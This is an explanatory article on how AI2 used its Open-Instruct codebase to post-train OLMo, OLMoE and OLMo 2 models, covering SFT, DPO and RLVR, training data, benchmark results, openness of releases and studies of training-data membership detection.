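# How AI2 used Open-Instruct to post-train its OLMo, OLMoE, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models

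## Open-Instruct and what a fully open model releases

Open-Instruct is a public codebase for training language models to follow instructions. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2, now styled Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it in June 2023. AI2 has used it to turn raw language models into assistants and, more recently, into models that reason at length before they answer. AI2 developed its methods under the name Tülu, mostly on Meta's Llama models, then applied them to OLMo, a family of models that it trains itself and whose data, code and weights anyone can download.

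Every such model starts as a base model, which its developers train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because some web pages list questions one after another. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model usable. Since late 2024, AI2's standard recipe has had three stages, and each needs a different kind of data.

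### The three stages of post-training

In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss falls as the written answer becomes more probable. A real example comes from Tülu 2, AI2's second recipe. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, wrote 140 examples by hand for prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", so that the model would give its own name and developer. They also threw out examples that mentioned other models, such as GPT-4 or Claude, which would have taught it the opposite.

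Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, for a ten-year-old. One answer explains it in three plain sentences and the other recites the physics of scattering. A judge prefers the plain one, and the training example consists of the prompt, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y^+) - s(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)$$

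Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the score $s(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer is under the current model than under that copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. Before training, the model and the copy are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

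The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the intuition that each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, but both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Plain DPO also doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer is. It is appealing because it is simpler than earlier methods, which trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with this one loss.

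Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written answer at all, only a question and a program that can check the result. Take a word problem: a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls, so how many are left? The training example holds the question and the number 26. The model writes several attempts, the program reads the final number in each, and the reward is

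$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reinforcement learning algorithm (AI2 has used PPO and GRPO) then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This kind of checker doesn't assess the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. The method suits mathematics, code that must pass tests, and instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. It can't be applied directly to the sky question, because nobody can write down the one correct answer.

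### How Open-Instruct grew

According to *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the project's front page, the repository contains code for all three stages and links to the models AI2 trained with it. It also contains evaluation code, but AI2 no longer maintains that code and directs users to OLMES, a separate evaluation suite.

The first version, released on 9 June 2023, included code for SFT and evaluation and came with the first Tülu, a set of finetuned LLaMA models. LLaMA's licence prevented Ai2 (2023) from distributing those models directly, so Ai2 published the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain Meta's weights themselves and add the differences with a script. The code was under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence from early on.

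AI2 added DPO to Open-Instruct on 27 November 2023 with Tülu 2, which it built on Llama 2 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO dates to May 2023 but spread only after people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked answers.

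Their results are an early measurement of which abilities a post-training stage improves and which it harms. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 73.9% to 85.1% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 86.6% to 95.1%. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.6 to 35.8, which was enough to lower its average over all tests by 1.7 points.

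In July 2024 AI2 published a comparison of DPO and PPO and overhauled the codebase to support newer models. It introduced RLVR with Tülu 3 on 22 November 2024, and the acronym dates from the Tülu 3 paper, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The same release included updated recipes for Llama 3.1 and AI2's own OLMo 2, so by then both lines used the same tools. In February 2025 AI2 retrained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with GRPO, which improved its scores on almost every test. AI2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, using a recipe that Interconnects describes as an update of Tülu 3 for reasoning.

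Ai2 has recently used the Tülu name for work outside the Open-Instruct codebase. Its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter web research agent that has its own repository.

### An open recipe on a secret base

AI2 released all the models, data and code it produced for Tülu 2. UltraFeedback was also public, so Ivison and colleagues could inspect it, and they found that it contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the tests in their evaluation suite. They left TruthfulQA out of any comparison involving models trained on UltraFeedback. They could not rule out that OpenAI's GPT models had also been trained on test prompts. No one outside Meta could check Llama 2, the base of the main Tülu 2 models, for the same problem, because Meta has not published the model's two trillion training tokens.

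A Tülu model built on a Llama base is open only from the first finetuning example onwards, with everything before that kept secret, while an OLMo model is open from the start of pretraining. Most models that people call open are less open than either. They are open-weight, which means that their developers let anyone download the weights but keep the training data and the full recipe to themselves.

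| What the public gets | Typical open-weight model | Tülu on a Llama base | OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training data and code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints after SFT and DPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base model's training data | No | No | Yes |
| Base model's training code | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints from base training | No | No | Yes |

Fully open releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Like AI2, though, a Swiss public consortium has made a fully open release. Mozilla reports that it trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

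The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry is an outside review of Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a reasoning model from December 2025. The reviewers recorded that AI2 had released and documented the base model's training data, published the finetuning data "in a well-organized manner", and made both the base and final weights available. For training code, they linked to two repositories, including Open-Instruct. They found the code well commented and the technical report impressively detailed, and noted that Apache 2.0 is an approved open-source licence. They were tentative only about peer-reviewed papers, listing one conference paper and asking whether more were under review.

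A second rating is harder to assess because AI2 itself reported it. In November 2026, AI2 announced in *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* that Nextcloud, an open-source collaboration platform that Germany's federal government uses, had given Olmo 3 its top "Ethical AI" grade.

AI2 calls what it releases the "entire model flow". According to its launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, this includes the ability to trace the model back to its training data. The newest example, described in AI2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), goes further by including 1,707 checkpoints from different points in the training of five small base models. Researchers can use these checkpoints to find when an ability appears, or to restart training from that point with a different recipe.

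### What outsiders do with the data

Most users will never open a training set of several trillion tokens, but researchers do use open training data. AI2 wrote in November 2026 that independent researchers had used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Two studies from October 2026, neither of them by AI2, give more concrete examples. Both concern membership inference, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. Such a tool would be useful to copyright holders and to anyone who suspects that a model was trained on the test questions. To check whether a detector works, a researcher has to know which texts were in the training set, and that requires a model whose training data is public.

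Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, wanted to test detectors on every stage of training: pretraining, mid-training (a shorter phase on selected high-quality text, which finishes the base model) and post-training. They found only two model families that gave complete access to all three stages, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and chose OLMo 2 because Olmo 3 did not exist when they began.

They gathered "members", which were texts from the training data, and "non-members" from the same nine kinds of source, ranging from web pages to RLVR problems. The hard part was making the two groups alike in everything except membership, since otherwise a detector could tell them apart by age or writing quality. Where AI2 had kept only text above some quality score, the researchers took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it, which they could do only because AI2 had published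 the cutoff. They also matched dates and vocabulary, searched the whole training corpus, and dropped any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with it. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on the words alone, with no access to the model, and it did no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues then ran 18 detection methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.0. The best methods reached 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest tested, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how well an ordinary file compressor shrinks it. Curated mathematics was the main exception. The better detectors averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, compared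 with 0.57 on mathematical text from the web.

When the researchers stopped matching the two groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42. On the web mathematics, one method gained 0.29 while another lost 0.31. Many earlier benchmarks used groups that differed in date or source, so there is little reason to trust their results.

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, instead did the training themselves. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base and AI2's public post-training data, and for each stage they held back 250 examples each from mathematics, code, instruction following and general questions. They trained on the rest: 2.15 million examples for SFT, 260,000 pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The held-back examples became the non-members, so membership was certain by construction. However, they began DPO and reinforcement learning from AI2's own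 checkpoints, and AI2's earlier stages may already have included some of the held-back prompts.

Zhang and colleagues compared 12 methods, the best of which averaged an AUC of 0.529. Detection worked best after SFT, where the top method scored 0.618 on general questions, compared with 0.544 after DPO and 0.470 after reinforcement learning. They suggest that the loss functions explain the difference. SFT raises the probability of an exact text, DPO only widens the gap between the probabilities of two texts, and reinforcement learning works on answers that the model wrote itself. With all other settings fixed, detection fell almost to chance once the training set reached 100,000 examples, a small fraction of what AI2 uses. Comparing the model with its own base model improved results on the smaller runs but added at most 0.02 at full scale.

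The gap between the two headline figures, 0.68 and 0.529, narrows when the curated mathematics is excluded, since the better detectors in OLMo-DETECT then averaged 0.55 on post-training data. The studies disagree more about which detector to use. Min-K%++ performed best in WildTrace but was one of the weaker methods in OLMo-DETECT.

Detection is therefore a poor substitute for disclosure of an open-weight model's training data. Someone who suspects that the developer trained on a particular benchmark has little evidence beyond the developer's word. GSM8K may be an exception, since the five best detectors from OLMo-DETECT averaged 0.97 on it for Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 32 billion.

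## The first OLMo-Instruct and OLMoE-Instruct models

AI2 released its first OLMo base model in February 2024, a little over two months after Tülu 2. It had 7 billion parameters, like the smallest Llama 2, and AI2 had trained it on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma, its own public dataset. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy et al., 2024) describes how AI2 turned the model into an assistant by reusing Tülu 2's data and its two training stages, SFT and then DPO.

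### Fitting Tülu 2 to OLMo 7B

The main obstacle was that AI2 had trained OLMo 7B on sequences of 2,048 tokens, while Tülu 2 allowed examples of up to 8,192. Ivison and colleagues had chosen the longer limit because it truncated only 20 of their 326,154 examples, while the shorter one would have truncated 63,900. Groeneveld and colleagues went back to 2,048 tokens but split long conversations into chunks, which kept all the text but meant that some chunks started in the middle of a conversation. They also replaced the 140 handwritten examples about the model's name and developer with examples about OLMo.

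For SFT, Groeneveld and colleagues chose a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of Tülu 2's, and three passes over the data instead of two, based on small pilot experiments. For DPO, they copied Tülu 2's settings, including its low learning rate, $\beta = 0.1$ and three passes over UltraFeedback, but removed the TruthfulQA prompts. They trained OLMo with Open-Instruct, whereas Ivison and colleagues had trained the main Tülu 2 models on Google's TPU chips with a codebase called EasyLM and had used Open-Instruct only for a less resource-intensive finetuning method.

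The table compares their results with those of Ivison and colleagues for Llama 2 at the same size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning puzzles, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. ToxiGen measures how often a model produces hateful text when a prompt invites it, so a lower score is better.

| Test | OLMo base | + SFT | + DPO | Llama 2 base | + SFT (Tülu 2) | + DPO (Tülu 2) |
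|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.3 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K | 8.5 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.7 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 45.5 |
| TydiQA | 32.3 | 35.2 | 21.7 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| HumanEval | 21.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 26.8 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 57.0 | 69.3 | – | 73.9 | 85.1 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic) | 81.4 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 77.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

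SFT improved every score. The largest gain was on MMLU, where the base model had scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A few hundred thousand chat examples can hardly have taught it that much law and medicine, so it probably learned mostly how to answer exam questions. The fall in toxic output also partly reflects a change of task. The researchers had the base model continue hateful text directly, but they gave the finetuned models a user message asking them to complete it.

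DPO cut toxic output to 1.7% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points. It also raised the TruthfulQA score from 41.2 to 52.0, a meaningful gain because the preference data no longer included the test's prompts. Scores on the other five tests in the table fell. The score on TydiQA, the multilingual test, fell by 13.5 points, compared with 1.9 points for the Llama 2 model of the same size.

### Two explanations for the gap to Llama 2

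OLMo's final scores were higher than those of most other chat models its size, but lower than Tülu 2's. Groeneveld and colleagues offered two possible reasons. Meta had reported that Llama 2's pretraining data was contaminated with MMLU test data, which would inflate its MMLU score. And AI2 had designed the Tülu mix for Llama models, so it might not suit OLMo.

Contamination explains little of the gap. After DPO, the gap was 4.5 points on MMLU, compared with 23.5 on GSM8K and 15.8 on AlpacaEval, which has no answer key to memorise. However, other tests may also have been in Llama 2's unpublished training data.

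The second explanation fits the numbers better. On GSM8K the two base models started only 3.5 points apart, yet SFT added 22 points to Llama 2's score and 7 to OLMo's, even though the mix contained GSM8K's own training problems. Llama 2 also gained more on BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval. But OLMo was trained with a tenth of Llama 2's learning rate and on shorter examples, and Llama 2 may have been a stronger base model with more mathematical ability for the examples to bring out. The paper doesn't include a run of Llama 2 with OLMo's settings, which would have separated these causes. Groeneveld and colleagues conceded that OLMo "may require different data mixing".

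### Falling maths scores in the July 2024 model

AI2 had a much better OLMo 7B base by July 2024, but the inherited recipe lowered its scores on math and reasoning benchmarks. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's scores at each stage for comparison with OLMoE. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the base scored 32.5, which fell to 25.0 after SFT and 9.0 after DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, DPO cut the score from 35.7 to 16.6.

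The loss is easy to miss because the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 70.9% to 83.5% during DPO, and the average printed in the table fell only from 49.3 to 49.1. However, the seven scores in each row average 50.0 before DPO and 46.0 after, so at least one number in the table must be wrong.

Muennighoff and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The model may have forgotten how to do the problems, or it may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. They largely followed the test setup of Ivison and colleagues, in which a program takes the last number in a response as the GSM8K answer and looks for the words "So the answer is" for BIG-Bench Hard. DPO had made Tülu 2's answers about 15% longer at this size, and a closing remark that contains another number would cause a correct GSM8K answer to be marked wrong.

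### OLMoE and its extra code and maths

AI2 released OLMoE with the company Contextual AI on 4 September 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary, or dense, model every token passes through all the parameters. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers instead holds 64 small networks called experts, and a component called the router picks 8 of them for each token. For an input $x$, the expert part of a layer computes

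$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \mathrm{Top\text{-}8}(r(x))} \mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i \; E_i(x)$$

where $r(x)$ holds the router's score for every expert, the softmax turns those scores into weights, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The model uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for any one token. It therefore runs about as cheaply as a dense model with 1 billion parameters but needs the memory of one with 7 billion.

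For OLMoE-Instruct, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Tülu 2 finetuning mix and added 156,526 coding examples, 98,750 maths examples from MetaMathQA, 9,500 human-written examples and 17,082 synthetic ones. The code and maths additions made up 42% of the new total of about 608,000 examples. The preference data was still UltraFeedback, with 60,800 pairs. In *OLMoE*, AI2's launch post for the model, Muennighoff (2024) called the result a preview of the Tülu 3 pipeline.

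The team finetuned with Open-Instruct, according to the paper's appendix. Ai2's README for the project gives the commands, which run `finetune.py` for SFT and `dpo_tune.py` for DPO from a version of the codebase adapted to OLMoE. One option weights every token equally in the SFT loss, which the team adopted to improve long answers. The SFT learning rate is constant at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in the appendix, but in the README it declines steadily from that value. SFT and DPO together took 47 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 61,000 for pretraining.

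SFT raised the GSM8K score from 3.0 to 40.5, and DPO raised it to 45.5. Muennighoff and colleagues think the extra maths data probably caused the gain from SFT, since the pretraining data contained little maths. They did not train a version without the extra data, but the size of the gain makes their explanation plausible. SFT also raised the HumanEval score from 22.4 to 51.6.

The further 5-point gain on GSM8K from DPO is much less certain. Every GSM8K score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With so few questions, a score in the forties has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When the team post-trained a checkpoint from before the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining, DPO lowered the score from 43.0 to 36.0.

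### Post-training without the load-balancing loss

A mixture-of-experts model can go wrong in pretraining if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the rest learn nothing. To prevent this, AI2 added a load-balancing loss, a penalty that grows as the distribution of tokens becomes more uneven. The full pretraining loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LB}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RZ}}$$

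where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LB}}$ is the load-balancing penalty and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RZ}}$ keeps the router's scores from growing too large.

Earlier research was inconclusive about whether to keep the penalty during finetuning, so Muennighoff and colleagues tried both. The model averaged 54.0 after SFT and 57.7 after DPO without the penalty, compared with 52.8 and 57.1 with it. They left it out, but the advantage is small. Most of the gap after DPO comes from a 3-point difference on GSM8K, and on the other six tests the models differ by only about 0.2 points on average. It is safer to conclude only that the penalty was unnecessary at this stage.

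The experts stayed in use without the load-balancing loss. During SFT, the imbalance fell slightly on the SFT data, from 12.22 to 12.16, though it rose on GitHub code, from 13.85 to 14.85. The researchers think finetuning disturbs the router little because it settles very early in pretraining. After only 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of its choices of expert already matched those of the finished base model, and after 40%, up to about 80% did.

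The paper contradicts itself on which version AI2 released. According to the main text, the team dropped the load-balancing penalty, but according to an appendix, they kept it for both SFT and DPO. The released files support the main text. On the model's download page, AI2 lists the load-balanced version as a separate experimental branch, and the README's training commands contain no setting for the penalty.

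### DPO against KTO

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried an alternative to DPO called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Both methods averaged 57.7. KTO scored higher on XSTest, a safety test (86.6 to 82.6), and DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval (84.0 to 81.6). AI2 chose DPO for the final model because it considered AlpacaEval less likely than the other tests to have leaked into training data.

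DPO and KTO tied, but each had some advantage in the comparison. AI2 had already tuned its DPO settings extensively for Tülu 2. For KTO, the team tried four combinations of optimizer and training length and kept the one that scored best on these same tests. Doubling KTO's training from 5,000 to 10,000 steps cut its XSTest score from 86.6 to 62.3. The team ran KTO with trl, a separate library, so the comparison provides little information about Open-Instruct itself.

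### Against the Qwen and DeepSeek chat models

OLMoE's average of 57.7 was the highest in the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 chat model scored 57.3 and DeepSeek's scored 57.0. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use more than twice as many parameters per token as OLMoE, and neither developer released its training data. The Qwen1.5 base model had been clearly stronger than OLMoE's, scoring 62.4 on MMLU against 54.1, so post-training seems to have closed the gap.

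OLMoE's lead depends on which tests are in the average. Qwen1.5 beat OLMoE by 7 points on MMLU, 10 on GSM8K and 5 on HumanEval, and the two were level on AlpacaEval. OLMoE was better at following precise instructions, scoring 48.1 on IFEval to Qwen1.5's 36.2, and at BIG-Bench Hard, where the Qwen chat model scored only 21.3. Without BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen1.5 would lead by about 2 points. DeepSeek's model was far better at code, scoring 70.1 on HumanEval to OLMoE's 54.8, but much weaker on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Matching larger open-weight models was still a good result for a fully open model.

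*OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*, an essay published with the release, took the near-identical results of DPO and KTO as a sign that AI2 could push this model's post-training further, and AI2 tried to do so four months later.

### The January 2025 version

AI2 released a new OLMoE in January 2025 and built an iPhone app that runs the model on the device. According to Ai2 (2025), the app needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. The post-training followed Tülu 3, which added RLVR after SFT and DPO. An early version of Ai2's model card lists a variant of the Tülu 3 SFT data made for OLMo, preference pairs prepared for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and, for RLVR, only GSM8K-style word problems. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but some of the training text came from other companies' models, so Google's Gemma terms of use also apply.

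Muennighoff and colleagues later added both versions' scores to the paper, on a new set of twelve tests. These are a selection:

| Test | Sept. 2024 SFT | Sept. 2024 DPO (final) | Jan. 2025 SFT | Jan. 2025 DPO | Jan. 2025 RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 39.7 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 51.4 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | 42.5 | 47.4 | 55.7 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
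| MATH | 8.2 | 8.2 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 34.7 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| IFEval | 41.2 | 45.3 | 56.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 57.4 | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 54.4 |

The final average rose from 39.8 to 49.8. Ai2's current model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct*, lists averages of 38.44 and 45.62 for the same two models, but only the paper's averages match the individual scores.

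Safety accounts for about a third of the gain, and all of that came from SFT. DPO had lowered safety by 14 points in the September model, and DPO and RLVR together lowered it by 4 in January. As its training data would suggest, RLVR added nearly 8 points on GSM8K and 1 on MATH but barely moved the overall average. HumanEval+, which checks HumanEval's solutions with stricter tests, fell by 3.2 points during RLVR and finished 4.5 below the September model. That 4.5-point gap is about seven of the 164 problems, so it may be partly noise, but the new recipe clearly did not improve coding.

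AI2 had also changed the base model, so not all 10 points can be credited to the recipe. Most of pretraining used the same data as before. According to FriendliAI's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125*, a copy of AI2's card for the new base, AI2 then trained for a final 100 billion tokens from the checkpoint at 5,033 billion. These tokens came from a curated mix that was 17.5% maths and 16.7% FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The new base averaged 1.6 points higher than the old one on ten standard tests, none of them in maths.

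AI2 did not publish a run of the old recipe on the new base, which would show how much the new recipe contributed, but the scores by stage allow an estimate. DPO and RLVR added 3.2 points to the January model, whereas DPO added 0.1 to the September model. The base is the same before and after these stages, so about 3 points of the improvement came from the new recipe, though a base trained on more maths may have responded better to RLVR.

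The other 6.9 points were already present after SFT, so they combine the effects of the new base and the new finetuning data. Safety and IFEval account for 3.7 of them. These gains very probably come from the finetuning data, since none of the six sources in the new pretraining mix is a safety dataset, though FLAN may have helped with instruction following. GSM8K, MATH and DROP account for another 3.4, much of which could come from the extra maths and FLAN in the base. About two-thirds of the 10 points can therefore be attributed to the Tülu 3 recipe with reasonable confidence, but the scores aren't enough to determine how much of the remaining third came from the recipe and how much from the base.

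## OLMo 2 Instruct

AI2 first applied the full Tülu 3 recipe to one of its own models with OLMo 2, shortly before the January 2025 OLMoE. It released models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) in November 2024, a 32B model in March 2025 and later a 1B model. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) found in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that all three stages of the recipe transferred easily from Llama 3.1, but they had to retune the training settings and rebuild the preference data under stricter licence rules.

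### Supervised finetuning

The SFT mix for the 7B and 13B models had 939,104 prompts and combined existing instruction datasets with synthetic examples. To keep the synthetic problems varied, AI2 gave a model descriptions of different people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked it to write a problem to suit each one.

AI2 had not trained OLMo 2 for multilingual tasks, so Walsh and colleagues tried removing all the multilingual data from the mix. The average score fell by about 0.5 points, and they concluded that the Tülu 3 mix is balanced and that cutting irrelevant parts won't easily improve it. But three of their 7B trial runs with the same listed settings differed by up to 0.4 points, presumably because of random seeds. Removing the data didn't help, but the drop is weak evidence that it did harm.

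For the 1B and 32B models, AI2 cut the mix to 866,138 prompts. It removed synthetic examples that mentioned a date cutoff, which it had linked to models inventing cutoff dates and opening answers with "As an AI language model". It also filtered the synthetic maths problems by majority vote, keeping a problem only if most of a model's five answers to it agreed.

### Building the preference pairs

AI2 had used about 60,000 preference pairs to train the first OLMo. For OLMo 2, it gathered about 367,000 prompts for the 7B model and 378,000 for the 13B. Sources included the SFT mix, UltraFeedback and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About a quarter of the prompts contained a precise requirement, such as a set number of paragraphs.

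AI2 then collected answers from about 20 outside models and from development versions of OLMo 2. Answers from the model being trained are called on-policy. With them, DPO can correct the model's own mistakes, not only those of other models. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and AI2 averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and AI2 drew the "rejected" one at random from the rest.

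Suppose the prompt asks for three causes of the First World War in one sentence each. With four answers and invented ratings out of 5, the result might be:

| Answer from | Helpful | Truthful | Honest | Follows instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Falcon 7B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

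AI2 uses Qwen's answer as the chosen one and picks the rejected answer at random from the other three. DPO treats all the resulting pairs alike, although a pair with OLMo 2's own answer shows the model how to improve on what it already writes, while the contrast with Falcon's answer is so easy that the model may learn little from it.

According to Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-DPO*, an early model card, AI2 used a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

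$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

Without division by the number of tokens, a long answer can get a large score just because it has more tokens. The division is also why AI2 set $\beta$ to 5, up from 0.1 for the first OLMo. For two answers of 50 tokens each, a $\beta$ of 5 in the length-normalized version has the same effect as 0.1 in plain DPO.

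### PPO for the 7B and 13B models, GRPO for the 1B and 32B

For RLVR, AI2 used the training problems from GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) and prompts with constraints that a program can check. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the DPO model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(q,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

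The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. PPO and GRPO both compute an "advantage" for each token, which is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse, and then make tokens with positive advantages more likely. They differ in how they estimate the expected score.

PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. If it predicts 0.3 halfway through, the tokens around that point get an advantage of roughly $+0.7$ if the final answer is right and $-0.3$ if it is wrong. AI2 initialized the value function from a reward model trained on the preference pairs, because this had raised scores in the Tülu 3 work. The reward still came from the checking program.

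GRPO has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

For the 32B model, AI2 generated 16 answers per prompt. If 4 of them are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one answer is correct, it gets $+3.87$, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO saves the memory that a second large network would need, but it requires generating many answers per prompt.

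The 13B model needed three PPO runs. After the first, on the full mix, Walsh and colleagues found that it scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model. They did a second run on GSM8K problems alone and a third on MATH problems alone, resetting the value function each time. Over the three runs, GSM8K rose from 82.3 to 87.4 and MATH from 35.2 to 39.2. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct-RLVR2* (2024) is the model from the second run, so researchers can examine that step separately.

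AI2 trained the 32B model with GRPO in a single run on the full mix. The model card, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, includes the exact command. The job used 40 H100 GPUs, 28 for training and 12 for generating answers. Each step covered 112 prompts and 1,792 answers. AI2 had set a limit of 10 million but chose the checkpoint from step 320, after 573,440 answers.

### Higher learning rates

Walsh and colleagues' main finding from tuning was that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than Tülu 3 had used for Llama 3.1. For DPO on the 7B and 13B models, they tried five rates, starting from Tülu 2's $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The best rate for the 7B model was $1 \times 10^{-6}$, the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better. For the 32B model, they tried rates up to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and chose $2 \times 10^{-6}$, four times the Tülu 2 rate.

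The published SFT trials are weaker evidence. The best 7B run averaged 49.97 at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, but a run at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with one more pass over the data reached 49.76, which is within the spread of the repeated runs. The loss function mattered more, since summing the loss over all tokens gave 49.76 and averaging it gave 48.25 at the same learning rate and number of passes. Averaging within small batches gives extra weight to tokens in short examples, a problem AI2 had also avoided with OLMoE.

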